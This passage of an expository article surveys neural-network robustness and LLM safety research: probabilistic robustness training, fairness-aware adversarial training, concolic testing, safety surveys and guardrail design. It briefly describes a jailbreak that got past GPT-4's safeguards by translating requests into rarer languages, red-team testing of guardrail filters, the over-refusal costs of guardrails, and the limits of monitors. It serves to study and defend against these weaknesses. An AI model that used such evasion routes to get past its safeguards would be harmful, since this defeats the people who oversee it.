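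The reported stopping times don't match the printed formula. After 100 altered prompts without a failure, the margin at 99% confidence is still about 0.26, and it stays above 0.2 even at much lower confidence levels, so the lower bound can't reach 0.8. Reaching 0.8 at 99% confidence would take at least 169 prompts. This doesn't affect the method, but the savings are probably smaller than reported.

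Another weakness is that ProTIP's inner test treats a failure to detect a difference as evidence that there is none, so a test with too few pictures makes the model look more robust. CLIP also scores only how well the pictures match the prompt, so the test misses a typo that changes the pictures without worsening the match.

### Training on typical or worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training improves a network's robustness by preparing it for the worst case. If rare failures are acceptable, training on sampled perturbations seems a natural alternative. The simplest version, corruption training, adds random noise to every image.

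PRASS, which Tianle Zhang, Ruan and colleagues published in 2024, gives more weight to the harmful samples. It minimises the *entropic value-at-risk* of the loss $L$ over random perturbations:

$$\mathrm{EVaR} = \inf_{t>0} \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{tL}]}{\alpha}$$

The exponential makes large losses dominate, and a smaller $\alpha$ moves the result closer to the worst case. Suppose nine of ten sampled perturbations give a loss of 0.1 and one gives 2.1. The average loss is 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the entropic value-at-risk is about 1.83. An older measure, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), averages the worst fifth of the losses and gives 1.1.

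Zhang and colleagues, including Ruan, compared 13 training methods in PRBench, a benchmark covering 229 models, seven datasets and ten network designs. Adversarial training usually beat the methods designed for probabilistic robustness on both probabilistic and worst-case robustness. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. The CVaR row is only indirect evidence about PRASS, which PRBench puts in the same category as CVaR training.

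| Training method | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.12 | Seconds per training round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Corruption (uniform noise) | 94.17% | 0.02% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 49.18% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |
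| AT-PR | 86.35% | 47.39% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 160 |

AT-PR, a hybrid method from a paper Ruan also co-wrote, runs several attacks on each image and trains on the adversarial example with the largest surrounding region of errors. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it had slightly lower accuracy under attack and slightly higher scores on the other measures in the table, but training took more than five times as long.

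Adversarial training and AT-PR also generalised less well than the methods that train on random perturbations. At a radius of 0.03, their probabilistic robustness was 11.4 and 11.7 percentage points lower, respectively, on test images than on training images, compared with 3.9 points for CVaR. The authors still suggest, cautiously, that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness, because adversarial training improves it "for free".

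That conclusion depends on which images are counted. The paper averages robustness only over images that a network classifies correctly without noise, although it cites the view, from earlier work, that a misclassified image should have a robustness of zero. Including those images as zeros multiplies each robustness figure by the network's accuracy without noise. At radius 0.03, corruption training then gets 93.3%, standard training 92.6% and adversarial training only 83.5%. At radius 0.12, adversarial training is ahead again, with 79.5% against 66.4% for corruption training. Adversarial training may therefore make a network worse if the expected noise is slight and nobody is attacking.

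*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) presents newer evidence that a dedicated method can help. Zhao and Khastgir also worked on PRBench. The method draws adversarial examples at random, favouring those both close to the original image and likely to fool the network, and gives slightly less weight to the most extreme. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a wide ResNet trained this way reached a probabilistic robustness of 67.12% at noise scale 0.2, compared with 58.99% for ordinary adversarial training and 66.51% for the best rival. At scale 0.1, the gain over ordinary adversarial training was only 0.2 points. Accuracy under a worst-case attack fell from 24.04% to 17.26%.

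The theory does not explain these gains well. The paper proves a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, and its method trains the network to raise that bound. In effect, the bound shows that errors are rare if the average loss under random noise is low, and the way to raise it is to train on random noise, which is corruption training and did worse in PRBench. The practical algorithm departs from the theory by weighting examples almost equally. With the suggested setting of 0.001, an example whose loss is higher by 5 gets only 0.5% less weight. Removing the weights lowered the wide ResNet's score by about 3 points on CIFAR-100 but made no difference to a ResNet-18, so the gains probably come mostly from how the method chooses its examples.

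### Classes that adversarial training leaves behind

In their 2024 work on fairness-aware adversarial learning (FAAL), Zhang and colleagues add a step to adversarial training to narrow the gap in robustness between classes such as automobiles and cats. Before each update of the network, FAAL finds the worst weighting of the classes as well as the worst perturbation of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{d(U,q)\le\tau} \; \sum_{c} q_c \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_c} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$$

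$\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\ell$ for its loss, $P_c$ for the images of class $c$, and $q_c$ for that class's weight. The constraint keeps the weights within a distance $\tau$ of equal weights $U$. Without it, the network would train only on its worst class. With ten classes and $\tau = 0.5$, the setting for CIFAR-10, one class can receive at most about 57% of the total weight. FAAL recalculates the weights for every batch of images, which adds about 2% to the training time.

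Fine-tuning an adversarially trained network with FAAL for two rounds raised its accuracy on the worst class under AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks, from 24.4% to 35.7%. Average accuracy under attack fell from 52.46% to 50.81%, and accuracy without an attack barely changed. An earlier method, FRL, reached 33.1% on the worst class after 80 rounds, with an average of 46.97%. On a network that started with higher accuracy under attack, the basic version of FAAL raised worst-class accuracy from 25.8% to 30.6%, but the average fell more, from 56.18% to 49.87%. A version that also perturbs the network's weights during training did better, reaching 37% on the worst class and 53.93% on average.

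Training a smaller network from scratch with FAAL gave 33.7% on the worst class, compared with 12.9% for ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, however, fine-tuning raised the worst class only from 1% to 2%, and training from scratch reached 3%. Each CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, so these gains amount to one or two images. A later paper, *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), replaces the numerical search for the class weights with an exact formula, but does not explain why adversarial training splits the classes into a more robust and a less robust group.

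## Testing, surveys and the case for designed guardrails

Each guarantee described so far covers a stated perturbation set or distribution, and most become harder to compute as networks or inputs grow. Software engineers face the same problem and usually settle for testing, running a program on chosen inputs and measuring how much of its code the tests exercise. Ruan has helped adapt this approach to neural networks. He has also co-written surveys and a position paper on how to assure systems that nobody can yet verify.

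### Concolic testing

For ordinary software, a basic measure is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes. The equivalent for a network is neuron coverage, the share of hidden neurons that at least one test switches on. Random inputs may exercise the same neurons again and again. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, a group that included Ruan, therefore adapted a technique that goes looking for the gaps. Its name combines "concrete" and "symbolic". Their tool, DeepConcolic, can start from a single image and repeats four steps:

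1. Run the network on the images collected so far, and pick an unmet requirement that one of them nearly meets, such as a neuron that is only just off.
2. Fix the on or off state of every neuron in the earlier layers, and require the chosen neuron to switch on.
3. Solve for the smallest change to the image that satisfies these conditions. With the states fixed, the network is linear up to that neuron, so a standard linear-programming solver can do this quickly or report that no such image exists.
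4. Keep the new image if it is close enough to one whose correct label is known.

Suppose a neuron computes $x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.4$ and the nearest existing test is (0.7, 0.2). The result is −0.1, so the neuron is off. Changing each input by 0.034, to (0.734, 0.166), raises the result to 0.002 and switches the neuron on. Random search would find such a point easily with two inputs, but it might never find one with thousands of pixels and a neuron many layers deep.

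At the end, DeepConcolic compares the network's label for each new image with its label for the closest original. If the labels differ, the new image is an adversarial example. The table shows the results for neuron coverage on two small image classifiers.

| Images and distance measure | Neurons covered | Adversarial examples among the tests |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $L_\infty$ | 97.60% | 13.93% |
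| MNIST, Hamming | 95.91% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 84.98% | 0.79% |
| CIFAR-10, Hamming | 98.63% | 5.59% |

An earlier tool, DeepXplore, covered 78% to 83% of the neurons in the same networks, but it finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a time limit of 12 hours. Some of DeepConcolic's adversarial examples differed from the original image by a single pixel, or by one brightness step out of 255.

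Sun and colleagues also searched for pairs of nearby images between which the network's output changes quickly. The change in output divided by the distance between the images is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant $K$. For one MNIST image, a million random pairs gave no ratio above 3.23, but the directed search reached 10.38. An estimate from the random pairs would therefore have been less than a third of the true constant. Tools such as DeepGO, which can estimate $K$ from the slopes they observe, could also underestimate it, although DeepGO doesn't choose its points at random.

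### Does coverage track faults?

The table also shows that the two MNIST runs covered almost the same share of neurons, but one produced adversarial examples at 26 times the rate of the other. Sun and colleagues recommend examining coverage criteria under several distance measures. More critically, the result could also suggest that neuron coverage is a poor guide to how many faults remain.

The structure of neural networks gives a reason to expect this. An input to a conventional program follows one path, so a statement that no test runs can hide a bug. In a network, many neurons contribute to every answer and a single one rarely decides it. Huang, Kroening, Ruan and colleagues (2018) accept this point in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* and conclude that covering individual neurons does not test what a network actually does. One image that switched on every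 neuron would achieve full neuron coverage but test only one of the network's many possible on-off patterns.

The best reply is to test how neurons act together. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts a criterion from aviation, where tests of the most critical software must show that each condition can change a decision by itself. The network version pairs a neuron in one layer with a neuron in the next. It requires two inputs that put both neurons in different states while every other neuron in the first one's layer stays in the same state. Two adjacent layers of 100 neurons each have 10,000 such pairs to cover, compared with 200 single neurons.

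This is a more demanding standard, but the 2018 experiments don't show that it finds more faults. Only 0.02% of the resulting tests on MNIST and 0.36% on CIFAR-10 were adversarial examples. Those runs tested a subset of the neurons and started from 1,000 images, so the rates are not directly comparable with those in the table.

I think a weaker defence of coverage still holds, which is that it is useful as a list of things still to try.

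Low coverage shows what the tests have missed, and an adversarial example is a real failure however the tool found it, provided a person would still give the image its original label. But a coverage percentage cannot support a claim about how often a network fails, whereas random sampling, as in PRoA, can do so for a stated distribution.

Ruan has also co-developed attacks that demonstrate failures without using a coverage target. One is GUAP, a 2020 universal attack that combines pixel shifts with added noise. In later work on driving models, he and his colleagues showed that small changes to a camera image could alter the steering.

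### Sorting methods by their guarantees

The 2020 survey by Huang and colleagues in *Computer Science Review* covers 202 papers, most of them published after 2017. Huang and colleagues define trustworthiness as certification plus explanation, based on practice in the car and aircraft industries. In those industries, a manufacturer must satisfy an authority before selling a product, and investigators must be able to explain any unexpected behaviour afterwards. Two of the survey's four parts, verification and testing, serve certification, and a third, interpretability, serves explanation. The fourth covers attacks and defences, which offer no clear assurance themselves but provide ideas for certification.

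The authors sort verification methods by what a user can conclude from the result. Constraint solvers such as Reluplex give a deterministic guarantee, a definite yes or no. Methods that pass a simplified shape covering the possible values through the layers give a one-sided bound, which may be too loose to settle the question. DeepGO and DeepGame are among the methods that compute upper and lower bounds converging on the true value. Statistical methods give guarantees that hold with a stated probability.

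This order helps anyone who has to rely on a certificate, but it doesn't separate the strength of a guarantee from the assumptions behind it. DeepGO, for example, belongs in the converging group only when its $K$ is a true upper bound. The authors do report a similar problem with CLEVER, a statistical method that estimates a Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients and can therefore overstate robustness.

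They called for distance measures closer to human perception, tighter bounds on large networks, and methods for recurrent networks and for agents that act over many steps. Ruan's later papers took up several of these problems. They also wanted to use evidence about one network to support a claim about a whole system, such as that it has a 99% chance of operating correctly for the next 100 days. They noted that the field had no general language for specifying what a network should do, because developers train networks on examples instead of writing down the intended behaviour. Huang, Gaojie Jin and Ruan covered many of the same topics in a 2023 textbook, *Machine Learning Safety*.

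### What changes with large language models

The lack of specifications became a more serious problem when the group turned to chatbots. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) keeps the earlier idea of combining several kinds of evidence. Testers first look for failures, and only models that pass go on to verification, because it takes so many resources. After release, a runtime monitor checks for problems. Regulation and ethical principles apply at every stage.

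Some verification methods had already moved from images to text. Randomized smoothing, for example, can make many copies of a sentence with random words hidden, classify each copy and take a majority vote. But these methods worked on classifiers much smaller than a modern chatbot, and the authors knew of no research that verified a large language model. They gave several reasons for this lack of research.

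These models commonly have more than 10 billion weights, too many for methods that analyse every one. The authors consider black-box methods more promising and name DeepGO and GeoRobust as examples. But those tools succeeded by searching over a few numbers, whereas a 50-word prompt with four possible choices for each word has about $10^{30}$ versions. Another suggestion is to compress a model and verify the smaller one, but the certificate would not apply to the original unless someone also proved that the two behave alike. Progress since then has been limited, and even the 2026 verification competition used only very small transformers.

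Text also has no natural order that would let a test generator change one sentence gradually into another, the way it can gradually brighten a pixel. And a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so one good answer isn't enough to tell whether it passes. ProTIP handles this variation in image generators by comparing distributions of outputs.

The hardest problem in testing is deciding what counts as a correct answer. In the authors' formal account, a model passes if its response is similar to a human's "under certain criteria", and nearly all the difficulty is in choosing those criteria. An image label is right or wrong, but two good answers to a medical question may have few words in common, and a dangerous answer may differ from a good one only by the word "not".

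Runtime monitors avoid some of the computation. A typical monitor scores how familiar each input looks and flags inputs that score below a threshold, which takes little time compared with running the model. For models that write free text, however, researchers had not agreed on what "unfamiliar" means. Outsiders also often cannot check whether an input is unfamiliar, because developers rarely release their training data.

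### The argument for designing guardrails

A guardrail is a related safeguard that checks or filters what goes into or comes out of a language model. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, a position paper whose authors include Ruan and Huang, argue that developers should build guardrails as carefully as safety-critical software. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

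- Retraining a large model is expensive, and outsiders cannot change a closed one, so some protection has to work on inputs and outputs.
- A guardrail may have to prevent offensive content, unfair treatment, privacy breaches and false statements all at once. These requirements can conflict, and they vary with the setting. A system for crime prevention, for instance, cannot avoid the word "guns".
- Existing tools let developers write rules but offer no principled way to resolve conflicts between them, and seldom any guarantee that they work.
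- Defences that rely only on experiments tend to fail against stronger attacks.
- Developers should therefore define the requirements for each application, design for them as a whole, and verify and test the result, as industrial standards for cars and aircraft demand.

The authors examined three open-source tools. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained to sort conversations into categories that the user defines, so its reliability depends on how well it interprets those categories. Nvidia's NeMo finds the stored examples closest to a request and follows a scripted conversation, so its effectiveness depends heavily on the matching. Guardrails AI checks whether an output has the required structure and can use extra classifiers, such as one that detects toxic language. If a check fails, it prompts the model to try again. At the time, it worked only on text.

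To handle conflicts between requirements, Dong and colleagues propose combining logic with decision theory and comparing designs on a Pareto front, the set of options that no alternative beats on every requirement. Suppose guardrail A blocks 99% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, while B blocks 95% and 2%. A third that blocks 94% and 5% is not on the front because B is better on both counts, which leaves a choice between A and B. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, A stops 40 more of them than B but also refuses about 80,000 more harmless ones. Dong and colleagues would leave such decisions to a group of experts from several disciplines, who would have to justify them for the specific application.

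Their evidence that guardrails make models less useful is weaker. They cite a finding that ChatGPT's answers to sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140 between March and June 2023. But the model itself may have changed in those months, and they also cite critics who attribute its changed behaviour to further training.

They favour a neural-symbolic design, which combines learned models with explicit rules. The learned part would handle common cases, for which there is plenty of data, and the rules would handle rare ones. This would make some decisions easier to explain. But somebody must foresee a rare case to write a rule for it, and attackers look for cases that nobody foresaw. The paper does not build such a guardrail or compare one with a purely learned filter. A longer survey, *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), makes the same recommendation.

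The authors also want certificates, ideally covering every attack within a permitted perturbation limit. It is hard to see what that limit should be for text. They mention an attack that got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating requests into less widely used languages. A translated request may share no words with the original, so a certificate for small changes in wording would not cover it.

### Guardrails since 2024

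Later evidence supports Dong and colleagues' call for clear requirements more than their proposed architecture. In 2025 Anthropic described *Constitutional Classifiers*, filters trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, outside testers found no single technique that made the guarded model answer most of the forbidden questions in full. That version refused too many harmless requests, but a later one raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points, although it needed about 24% more computation. This fits the paper's advice to design guardrails for specific, well-defined situations. But the filters were language models without the kind of symbolic component the paper recommends, and the evidence for them came from experiments, not proof.

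*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a limit that applies to any guardrail design. If a model can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. For example, no program can perfectly enforce a rule against code that would ever delete a file, because no algorithm can predict what every possible piece of code will do.

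For such a policy, a guardrail that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. If it wrongly blocked only a finite number, someone could list them as exceptions and obtain the perfect guardrail that the theorem rules out.

The theorem has limited practical consequences. If output length is capped, only finitely many texts are possible, so a complete list of verdicts exists in principle, though it would be far too long to use. The theorem also does not establish an error rate, and a guardrail could be wrong in infinitely many cases that almost never arise. To measure errors in practice, it helps to separate the filter from the model. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) does this by defining a guardrail as a step applied after the model answers.

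CeTAD, a 2025 paper that Ruan co-wrote, attempts to bring certificates to models that take both images and text. It addresses attacks in which an altered picture leads the model to give a harmful answer. The method adds random noise, as in randomized smoothing, and uses a distance between harmful and intended responses to judge the result. This distance is a numerical score, which suits free text better than a fixed set of labels. However, if the score misses a kind of harm, a proof that the score stays within bounds offers no protection against that harm.

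### Positions on risk and governance

Ruan does not appear to have made prominent public statements of his own about AI risk or regulation. The papers he co-wrote treat safety mainly as a matter of engineering and certification. Huang and colleagues argue that before releasing a system, developers should show an authority that it meets its requirements, as aircraft makers do. In their position paper, Dong and colleagues discuss risks including misinformation, crime, bias, leaks of personal data and false answers.

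They suggest that people could watermark text they consider private or copyrighted, and that developers should agree not to train on it. Developers would also have to provide an automatic way to check whether a marked text was in the training data, and to remove its influence from the model if it was. For guardrails, they want a structured argument that presents the evidence for a system's safety in a form that its users and other affected groups can examine.
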